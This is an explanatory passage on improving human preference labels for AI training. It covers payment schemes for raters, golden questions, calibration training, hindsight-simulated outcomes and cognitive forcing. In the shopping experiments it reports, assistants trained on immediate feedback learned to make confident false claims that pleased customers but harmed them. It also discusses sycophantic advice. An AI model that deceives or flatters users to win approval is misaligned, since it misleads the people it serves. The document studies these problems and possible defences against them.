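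Honest labelling earns the most on average under these schemes, but many employers pay a bonus only to workers who reach some threshold. Under the peer truth serum, a rater who needs a high score could gamble by always giving the rare label. In the example, she would earn the top payment on 30% of items, compared with 12% if she labelled honestly. Zhang and colleagues designed a scheme called enforced agreement to remove this temptation. It fixes in advance how many times each label may count. If the limit is five "left" and five "right" and a rater picks "left" eight times, the scheme changes three of those, chosen at random, to "right" before comparing her labels with a colleague's.

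With two possible labels, honest raters under enforced agreement are at least as likely as dishonest ones to reach any score threshold. This holds if their colleagues are honest and if seeing one label makes it more likely that a colleague saw the same one. With more than two labels, such as the six grades in HelpSteer3-Preference, honesty is best only on average. In the researchers' simulations with two labels, the scheme usually responded more clearly to a rater's effort than other schemes with the same guarantee.

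### When raters share the bias

In this research, "truthful" means that raters report their own impressions. A rater who is misled by a confident tone can report her impression truthfully and still choose the false answer. Better payment schemes therefore can't correct a bias that affects everyone's impressions equally. They may help if some raters recognise the error, but whether they do can depend on details such as how the project records the labels.

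In a hypothetical batch, the more confident answer is correct in half of the pairs. Colleagues choose it 90% of the time when it is correct and 70% when it is wrong. One rater always picks the more confident answer, and another always picks the correct one. The more confident answer and the correct answer each appear on the left half the time.

| Payment scheme | Always picks the confident answer | Always picks the correct answer |
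|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correlated agreement, labels recorded as "left" or "right" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correlated agreement, labels recorded as "confident" or "cautious" | 0 | 0.10 |

With "left" and "right" labels, correlated agreement pays the biased rater three times as much as the accurate one. The biased rater's choices vary from item to item, so the scheme treats her agreement with colleagues as a sign that she is informed. The guarantees of honesty do not cover this case because they assume that each rater forms a single impression of each item. A rater who notices both the tone and the error has two impressions, and the tone better predicts her colleagues' choices.

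Recording the same choices as "confident" or "cautious" reverses the result. The biased rater now gives the same label every time and earns nothing, while the accurate rater earns 0.10 because her colleagues are somewhat less likely to choose the confident answer when it is false. A project could use this method to pay raters without an answer key, but it would have to identify the bias in advance and reliably tell which answer sounds more confident. The payment would still reward other shared preferences, such as one for longer answers. These results are calculated from invented numbers, and real raters might respond differently.

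The Bayesian truth serum is another partial solution. It asks raters to predict how others will label and, as De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) explain in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, pays for labels that are more common than predicted. Suppose 70% of raters favour a confident false answer and expect 90% to agree with them, while the other 30% know that the answer is persuasive and expect 70% to choose it. The average prediction is 84%, but only 70% choose the false answer, so the payment favours the correct minority. The result can reverse if the minority wrongly assumes that most people see the error. If the majority predicts 80% and the minority predicts 20%, the average is 62%, so the false answer is more common than predicted and the payment favours the majority.

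#### Correcting for known errors

Surrogate scoring rules compare a rater's answers with an imperfect reference, such as a colleague's label, and adjust the payment for how often that reference is wrong. Liu and Chen prove that the average payment is then the same as if the rater had been scored against the truth.

Suppose an expert review has found that colleagues choose the confident answer in 90% of the pairs where it is correct and 70% of those where it is false. A rater reports a 90% chance that a confident answer is correct. If she were paid 1 minus the Brier loss against the truth, she would earn 0.99 when the answer is correct and 0.19 when it is false. Under the surrogate rule, she earns 1.39 if a colleague chose the confident answer and loses 2.61 if not. Her average earnings are the same as if she were scored against the truth, at 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 2.61 = 0.99 when the answer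 is correct and 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 2.61 = 0.19 when it is false.

The correction works on average even though most colleagues choose the false answer, but it makes each payment very noisy. A rater could lose money on an item she judged well, so a project would need to average over many items. The proof also requires her errors to be independent of the colleague's, given the true answer. If both fall for the same especially persuasive answers, the correction is incomplete.

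Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without an expert, by measuring how often two or three raters give the same label. This version depends even more on independent errors, because agreement that comes from a shared bias can look like accuracy. Even with independent errors, it needs outside information about which of the two true answers is more common in the batch. Without that information, raters who are mostly right look the same as raters who reverse every label. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to identify a shared bias from votes alone.

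### Labels that someone can check later

Someone can check certain labels after the rater has finished, so those labels don't need a substitute for the truth. If two answers predict whether a law will pass by June, the project can pay the rater in July, when the outcome is known. A specialist can look up a tax deadline, compare a summary with its source or run a piece of code. The rater could report the probability that each answer's main claim is correct, and the project could pay her under the Brier rule once it knows whether the claim is correct.

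Checking every item would be expensive, but checking only a few weakens the incentive. Suppose reading an item carefully takes 40 cents' worth of a rater's time and lowers her chance of error from 40% to 10%. If the project checks 5% of items and fines her for each error it finds, careful reading lowers her chance of being fined on an item by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points. The fine would have to exceed about $27 to make the effort worthwhile. A bonus of the same size for each checked item she got right would have the same effect without the risk of losing money.

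De Alfaro and colleagues show that with direct spot checks, a supervisor's work must grow in proportion to the number of workers. They propose a hierarchy in which the supervisor checks only a few people at the top, and each worker shares one item with each person on the level below. Workers lose pay when their answer to a shared item differs from that of the person above them. The supervisor's workload then stays the same as more workers join, and the incentive is as strong at the lower levels as at the top, as long as enough of the workers are capable. But the scheme is meant for tasks with objective answers. If the people near the top preferred a confident tone in answers they couldn't check, those below them would have a reason to favour that tone in their own labels.

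### Golden questions about confidence

A project can also prepare checkable items in advance to catch a particular bias. Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is closer to the equator. One answer says it is undoubtedly Rome, because Italy has mild winters. The other says it is probably New York, which seems to lie slightly further south. The cautious answer is correct, since New York is at about 41 degrees north and Rome at about 42.

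As in the trials proposed earlier, the confident answer should be correct in half of the pairs, or raters could earn the bonus by always choosing the cautious one:

| Golden pair | Rater who follows confidence | Rater who follows caution | Rater who checks a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "Rome", cautious "New York" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Confident "New York", cautious "Rome" | Right | Wrong | Right |

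With five pairs of each type and a pass mark of eight, only raters who check the facts earn the bonus. Each pair should be about a different question, so raters don't recognise the pattern. The answers should also be similar in length and format, or raters could find another shortcut.

A reward model's certainty is a poor way to find pairs in which tone misleads many raters. Raters are likely to disagree on such pairs, and a model trained on their labels may be unsure about them or confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues rightly want golden questions to have clear answers, but a fact can be clear even when raters disagree about it, so experts should settle the answers from evidence. To produce more pairs, a project could adapt an automated process, described by de Alfaro and colleagues, that inserts common errors into items on which reliable workers gave matching answers. People would still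 have to identify the common types of error by hand, and an editor would also have to rewrite the faulty answer in a surer or more cautious tone.

Golden questions must also be hard to recognise. De Alfaro and colleagues warn that workers can work out which items they have in common and take care only over those. A project would have to replace its golden questions regularly, which adds to the cost. Raters who expect factual traps might also put less effort into judging other qualities, such as whether an answer is clear or complete.

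This design works less well for reassurance. It can cover reassurance that depends on a checkable claim, such as telling a worried user that a late tax return carries no penalty when it does. The set would also need pairs in which the user has nothing to worry about. But there is no checkable answer to how much sympathy to offer someone after an argument with a friend, so a golden question about that would pay raters for matching the taste of whoever wrote the key.

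## Showing judges what happened

Much of the advice that AI models give is best judged after the user has acted on it, but the rater almost never learns the outcome. People who get quick, frequent feedback on outcomes can become well calibrated, but they seem to learn mainly to state lower confidence, and much less to tell their sound judgments from unsound ones. A developer could also show raters a result before they label, so that they don't have to predict it. In a 2025 test on shopping advice, a model trained this way misled customers much less, although a language model stood in for the raters.

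### When feedback teaches

Weather forecasting offers unusually good conditions for learning. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out tomorrow, the result is rarely in dispute, and the next forecast concerns the same kind of event. There are also many forecasts to learn from. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts from two years. Like weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players get timely feedback and are very well calibrated, as Kelly and Mandel note in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Intelligence analysts rarely get timely feedback, if they get any.

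The number of cases matters because a single result is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose a judge claims to be 80% sure of each answer but is right 70% of the time. Over 20 answers, chance typically shifts her share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points, which is as large as her error. Over 200 answers, the shift is only about 3 points, so her overconfidence becomes visible.

The skill can be narrow even within one profession. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) studied four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the next high or low, and the ranges contained it about that often. The other two estimated the probability that a range of fixed width would contain it, and their estimates were considerably too high. Each group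 had only two people, so the difference could come from the people instead of the format.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of the channel's forecasts at 42 places in the United States. The near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not, and overall the channel predicted too much rain. Forecasters can easily see whether it rained, but someone still has to compare the forecasts with the results and correct them.

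Preference raters judge many cases but see almost no outcomes. Their items may also cover unrelated topics, such as tax, cooking and grief, so even a clear outcome on one item would teach them little about the next.

### Calibration training

A trainer can create the missing conditions with questions whose answers are known. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. After each session, they received detailed feedback on how well their stated probabilities matched their results, but did not learn the correct answers to individual questions.

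Calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the trainees already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before they began. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

Koriat and colleagues took the speed of the improvement as a sign that people had only learned to adjust the numbers they reported. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raise the same doubt about the few methods that had reduced overconfidence. People may have learned from these methods which way to move their probabilities without getting a better sense of how much they knew.

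A follow-up three months to a year after the training supports this reading. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 new or long-forgotten questions to 15 of the trainees, 12 untrained people and 8 experts who had studied calibration. The untrained group was overconfident by 5.7 percentage points. The trainees were slightly underconfident, and the experts were underconfident by 6.8 points, apparently because they were determined not to be overconfident.

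| Group | Answers given with 100% certainty | Share of those that were correct | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

The last column compares how much confidence rose from hard questions to easy ones with how much accuracy rose:

sensitivity = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard)

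A perfectly sensitive person would score 1. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.30 whose accuracy is 24 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones is only about 7 points more confident on the easy ones. The trainees claimed certainty far less often than untrained people did, but were no better at sensing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff add that the trainees' good overall calibration may have been partly luck, because the test was about as difficult as their training.

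Kelly and Mandel found a similar shift among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course included repeated tests with feedback and taught the analysts to imagine betting on their answers and to give reasons why they might be wrong. Before and after the course, they estimated city populations and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger.

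When the analysts gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, they were badly overconfident at first and much less so after the course (d = 1.17). On the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident at first, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). A researcher who had used only the ranges would therefore have called the course a success. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

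Raters might learn an equally crude rule from feedback and mark down every confident answer. To mark down only the wrong ones, a rater would have to notice how they differ from the right ones, and feedback on each item may help with this more than a summary would. Baranski and Petrusic gave people feedback after every trial in difficult perceptual tasks, and it improved their resolution, which is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. However, trials in a perceptual task are much more alike than users' questions are, so such feedback may help raters less.

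Judges learn different things from summaries of their results than from single results. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared several kinds of feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Showing people how their probabilities compared with their results improved calibration. Evidence on giving people only the correct answers is more mixed. Kelly and Mandel cite studies in which it helped, one in which people overcorrected into underconfidence, and one in which it added to overconfidence.

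### Three years of political forecasts

Good calibration is also possible on questions much messier than whether it will rain tomorrow. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in the US intelligence forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues also used. The 344 questions included who would win an election in Taiwan. The tournament's sponsor had left out events that looked too easy to predict.

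Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training explained probabilities, warned against overconfidence and included a practice test with feedback. On average, forecasters gave their favoured outcome a probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average of 9 in a review of earlier studies and 12 in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts.

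| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly lowered confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. The benefit of a single hour of training lasted for the whole forecasting year. Shorter training may also help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report that under 30 minutes of training with an app modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students predicting American football games.

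Even in the tournament, forecasters were right less often when they said they were 100% sure (84% of the time) than when they said 95% (90% of the time). Their ratings of their own expertise on each question were only weakly related to their accuracy. Letting raters choose the subjects they feel expert in may therefore help a labelling project less than its organisers expect.

It is unclear how much feedback contributed to these results, because every forecaster received Brier scores as questions closed, leaving no group without feedback for comparison. Forecasters with three years of experience were also no better calibrated than those with one, which is hard to explain if they were learning from results throughout. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback was important and may have kept the training from wearing off, but they can't separate its effect from those of the clear scoring,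 the training or the kind of person who volunteers to forecast for years.

### How outcomes mislead

Results can take a long time to arrive. The tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad. By then a rater has labelled thousands of other items and no longer remembers why she chose as she did.

A good judgment can also have a bad outcome. Suppose one answer recommends a plan that works 80% of the time, and another recommends one that works 60% of the time. If a rater sees one result for each plan, there is a 12% chance that the better plan fails while the worse one succeeds (0.2 × 0.6), and a 56% chance that both succeed or both fail. If she chooses the answer whose plan succeeded more often, and picks at random when they tie, she chooses the better answer only 60% of the time. If she sees ten results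 for each plan, she chooses it about 84% of the time.

This kind of error is random, so it weakens the signal in the labels without reversing it. Hindsight, however, adds an error that raters are likely to share. In the war experiment by Sanna and colleagues, students who knew the winner found that outcome more predictable, even when they tried to ignore what they knew.

A rater who learns that a plan failed may similarly feel that the assistant should have seen the failure coming, and may mark down an answer that honestly gave the plan an 80% chance of success. She may also misremember her own view, and if she believes she expected the failure all along, she won't learn from it. A project can limit this by recording her estimate of the plan's chances before she sees the result, then showing her both together.

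### Rating advice after seeing its result

In ordinary labelling, a rater who judges advice has to predict how it would turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards a model for raising false hopes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a simulator to predict what would happen if the user acted on the advice. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before judging.

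Consider a customer who needs a television with a certain feature. Buying one that has it is worth 1, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A particular set has a 20% chance of having the feature. If the assistant falsely claims to know that it does, the customer may become 95% sure and buy it. The two ways of judging then give opposite results:

value the customer expects = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

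value on average = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.60

An honest assistant would say that it doesn't know, and the customer would buy nothing, for a value of 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the false claim (0.90 against 0), while feedback after the result favours the honest answer (0 against −0.60). The simulator isn't given the assistant's sales talk, so making the talk more persuasive can't improve the simulated result.

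#### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shop assistant. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and often wanted the lowest price. The assistant could see a table of eight features for each of three products, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer could learn about the features only by asking.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided whether to buy anything, and then said which shop's service was more satisfactory. In the immediate condition, it answered right after its decision. In the "partial hindsight" condition, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The team collected 10,000 comparisons in each setting and used them to train two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

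The measure of actual benefit was 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell. In the main experiment with Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. In one example, the assistant trained with immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not specify the resolution. The assistant trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 television.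 Experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

#### The human study

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the finished Llama-3-8B assistants. Each person received a product requirement, chose which questions to ask, read prepared replies and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

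| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the result, so a developer who relied on these ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

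These people tested the assistants but did not supply the training labels. In a separate check, the majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten scenarios tested. This is encouraging, but it could easily happen even if the majority agreed with the model in only 80% of scenarios overall. The 30 people also chose between the shops after their conversations, with no mention of a simulated result, so the check does not show how human raters would use such a result, or whether hindsight would make them too harsh on reasonable advice that turned out badly.

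The task also suited the method, because a table determined whether a product was suitable and the fact revealed to the evaluator was the main component of the benefit score. Better results on other tests are therefore more surprising. Training the Llama-3-8B assistant with the method only on shopping raised its average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

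### Training raters or showing them results

A project can use results as feedback to train a rater, who then labels in the usual way, or it can show her a result before each label. Training costs less per label because the project collects the results only once. For example, a rater could label 200 pairs with known answers and then see, for each subject, how often she preferred the confident answer when it was right and when it was wrong. She might learn that a confident tone misleads her about tax but not about cooking.

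This kind of training targets false confidence, but the calibration studies suggest it would mainly make judges more cautious in general. Those studies also gave people feedback on their own certainty, not on how they responded to someone else's. Training judges to recognize empty comfort would be difficult for the same reason as writing golden questions about it, since both need known answers and these are lacking.

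Showing raters the result before they judge requires less of them. Suppose one answer confidently tells a user that a late tax return carries no penalty, and another says there may be a fine. Once a rater who knows nothing about tax reads that the first user was fined, the confident tone no longer matters much. The method works here because the claim could be checked and the harm came soon.

Showing raters the outcome can expose empty comfort when the comfort leads to a visible loss, as it would if the first answer had been soothing as well as sure. Other comfort does harm more slowly. Liang and colleagues prove that as a rater sees more of what follows, her choices approach those she would make with full knowledge, provided that later consequences count for less. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, a rater who sees the first 11 steps misses about 31% of the total weight, and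 one who sees the first 30 misses about 4%. If an assistant always takes a user's side, it may be many more than 30 steps before he loses a friend.

The assistant trained on results also did better on a test of how far answers shift to suit a user's preferences. It scored 66.7% (lower is better), compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after training on immediate feedback. This improvement is much smaller than the one in actual benefit to shoppers.

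### Errors in simulated outcomes

A simulated result can hide a rare harm. Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape, and 2% of such moles are cancerous. One answer says it is surely nothing, and the other advises seeing a doctor. A simulator that produces one realistic future will show a harmless mole 98% of the time. The doctor's visit then looks like a wasted afternoon, and the rater rewards the worse answer. A summary of many simulated futures would be fairer, because the rater would see that the reassuring answer misses a cancer in one case out of 50.

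Results also leave out what the user never discovers. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and, because it met the requirement, had no reason to complain about having paid $180 too much. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would also have had no reason to blame an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase.

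The simulator can be wrong. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small assistant's own model, which predicted results less accurately, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. If a simulator's mistakes are random and reverse 10% of the labels, they shrink the score gap between two close answers by about a fifth, as any other random reversals would.

Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. If a simulator wrongly predicts that late tax returns carry no penalty, it will show a good outcome after every answer that makes the same claim. The assistant may well make the same mistake, since language models learn from much the same text, and training would then reinforce it. The false result could also persuade a rater more than the false answer did, because it looks like evidence.

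Personal conflicts are even harder to simulate. To show what happens after a user refuses to apologise, a model has to predict how the other person will react, and it has only the user's account of that person. In their earlier experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were in the right. A simulated user who had become more convinced in this way might report being satisfied with the advice even as the friendship ended, so the rater should see what happened to the friendship as well as the user's reported satisfaction.

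A developer can test a simulator's predictions the way weather forecasts are tested. Users could report what happened in a sample of real cases, and the developer could check whether events that the simulator gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. If the predictions were accurate in this sense for questions about shopping and tax but not for questions about quarrels, raters could see simulated results for shopping and tax and judge the questions about quarrels without them.

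## Slowing raters down

Making people wait before they answer does little to improve their accuracy. In a large comparison of techniques, forced delays of 10 and 20 seconds and instructions to rely on reason all made almost no difference. Giving people a specific task, such as answering a question themselves before they see an AI's suggestion, has sometimes worked better. Extra time should help raters most when they can use it to check a fact. There is less reason to expect it to weaken the appeal of a comforting answer.

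### Waiting, reflecting and being made to think

"Deliberation" can mean having more time, such as when a timer locks the answer buttons, being told to think carefully, or completing a step that requires thought, such as writing down a reason. These are easy to confuse, but a person can wait out a delay or read an instruction without thinking any harder.

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (2022) compared all three. Isler and Yilmaz randomly assigned 3,667 adults in the United Kingdom to 18 conditions and gave everyone five questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days. Many people say it covers half the lake after 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

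| Technique | Median time on the five questions | Average correct | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two control groups) | 87–93 s | 2.2 | – |
| Recalling a time when careful reasoning paid off | 109 s | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 105 s | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Forced delay of 10 seconds per question | 100 s | 2.2 | −0.01 |
| Forced delay of 20 seconds per question | 139 s | 2.3 | 0.02 |
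| Payment of £0.20 per correct answer | 105 s | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Writing a reason for each answer | 389 s | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Short training beforehand | 113 s | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Longer training beforehand | 127 s | 3.2 | 0.58 |

The 10-second delay barely slowed anyone, because people in the control groups already took about 18 seconds per question. The 20-second delay made people take about 50% longer, but scores hardly changed. A delay should have helped with these questions, since anyone who doubts their first answer can easily check it, but waiting apparently didn't make people doubt it.

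Payment and written reasons had small effects, and each differed significantly from only one of the two control groups. Training worked best, even though people spent little extra time on the questions afterwards.

A 10-second limit made people less accurate (d = 0.38), and a 5-second limit lowered accuracy slightly more (d = 0.46). Many experiments compare hurried people with delayed people and have no group that works at its own pace. Here, that comparison would have shown a clear difference, but the time pressure would have caused it, not the delay. A labelling project might therefore gain more by removing reasons to rush, such as low pay per item, than by making raters wait.

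In two other conditions, people answered quickly and then had at least 10 seconds to reconsider. Their final answers were better than their first ones but no better than the control groups' answers, even when they had to write a reason for the final answer (d = 0.01). A labelling form that records a quick choice and then asks for a second look may only correct errors caused by answering quickly.

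### Thinking before seeing AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an early experiment with a simulated AI. They analysed the choices of 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

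Two designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing. One made people click to see the suggestion, another made them choose before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some people had no AI.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
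|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on the AI's wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing as with explanations. One reason is that people also relied less on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out in discussing this experiment.

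The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the 30-second wait may have helped even though the delays in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment did not. The timing could explain the difference, because people waited before they saw the AI's suggestion and could use that time to study the photograph and form their own view. A rater might similarly benefit more from a pause between the user's question and the two answers than from a pause after reading the answers.

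Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people disliked the designs that worked best. Their evidence is mainly a correlation between liking and trusting a system more and doing worse when its advice was wrong. On average, the forcing designs scored only slightly lower than the explanation designs for liking (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and trust (3.72 against 3.91), and neither difference was significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

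Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence after seeing AI recommendations. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, and they were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *AI Watchdog*, no known study had tested cognitive forcing against manipulative tactics in longer AI conversations.

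### Forced steps when people work with AI text

A rater compares texts, which is harder than picking an ingredient from a list. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used longer material, asking 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

Before giving final feedback, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

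People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question. But neither group's miss rate differed significantly from the control group's, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt is better than none. People rated the combination of prompts as the most helpful, but it did not make their feedback significantly more accurate.

The statistical analysis also leaves the result in doubt. In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that it was the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of being right. The adjusted analysis exactly reverses the raw ranking of all four groups and also reverses which tasks were harder, so a coding mistake is possible.

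In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to rating. Thirty-four employees of a large company wrote answers to questions about company policy, as training data for a chatbot. Each person completed eight tasks with a company document and an AI-suggested answer. Half of the suggestions were false.

Half of the tasks also included one of three cognitive forcing steps: people wrote their own answer first, read the document first, or saw highlights on passages that resembled the AI's text. False suggestions lowered the average quality score from 5.77 to 4.34, and none of the three steps significantly reduced this harm. People used part of the suggestion in 92% of tasks where it was accurate and 13% of tasks where it was false, so they already rejected most false suggestions without much help.

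Writing an answer first did not always protect people from the AI's errors. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's false claim about retirement benefits and submitted a version of it. Others added false AI text to a correct answer, even when the two conflicted. People who had to write first only some of the time also seemed to rely more on the AI the rest of the time, perhaps to save effort, but this could be chance.

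### Why slow answers are not better labels

A developer might be tempted to give more weight to labels that took longer. Research on response times suggests a different reading, in which a fast choice often reflects a clear preference and a slow one a close call. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model of this process. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses once the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. If r is how much more the person values A than B, and a is the height of the threshold, then:

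P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

Here tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap multiplied by 2a. If a is 1, a rater with a weak preference (r = 0.5) chooses A 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. With a strong preference (r = 2), she chooses A 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units.

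In the model, slowing down could also make labels worse. Suppose answer A is confident but wrong, and its tone gives the rater a weak preference for it. If she becomes more cautious and doubles her threshold, she takes about 3.3 times as long, and her chance of choosing A rises from 73% to 88%, because she follows her mistaken preference more consistently. Extra time improves the label only if it changes what she thinks of the answers, for example because she finds the error.

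Response times are also hard to interpret when people read text. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on preferences between images, where the time needed to take in the options varies less. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried response times on a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers. Treating each worker's faster choices as stronger preferences did not produce a better reward model, perhaps because the workers also had to record reasons and other judgments. Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair was more useful. Using it raised the score on a separate test by 3 percentage points, though workers can also agree because they share a bias.

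Spending too little time doesn't seem to explain why people change their minds either. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial pairs.

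When people departed from their usual choice, they took longer, averaging 11.4 to 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds, so haste probably didn't cause those departures. People were also less consistent when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal. The researchers did not control how long people took, so the study doesn't show what a forced delay would do. People did have to confirm each choice in a separate window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time.

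Raters of AI answers change their minds too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They were less consistent when they had originally called one answer only slightly better. A slow or unstable label may therefore mean that the two answers are close in quality, and asking the rater to take longer may not settle which is better.

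### Three ways to slow a rater

Suppose a user asks whether a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% returns to where it started. Answer A says that it certainly does. Answer B says that it probably ends up slightly lower. B is correct, because a price of £100 would rise to £120 and then fall to £96.

A project could have the rater write a short answer to the question before she sees A and B. If she works through an example, she will recognise A's mistake. But if she guesses that the price returns to £100, she may become more attached to the wrong answer, so the form should let her write "I don't know".

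The software could instead show both answers but lock the choice until the rater has checked the claim on which the answers differ. She would enter a calculation, give a source or record that she couldn't settle it. This is the most direct way to get new evidence from the extra time. The check also needs to be easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on AI only when checking the AI's work took less effort than doing the task alone. A calculator or search box next to the claim could help. The software would also have to pick an important claim, or the rater could spend her time confirming a trivial one.

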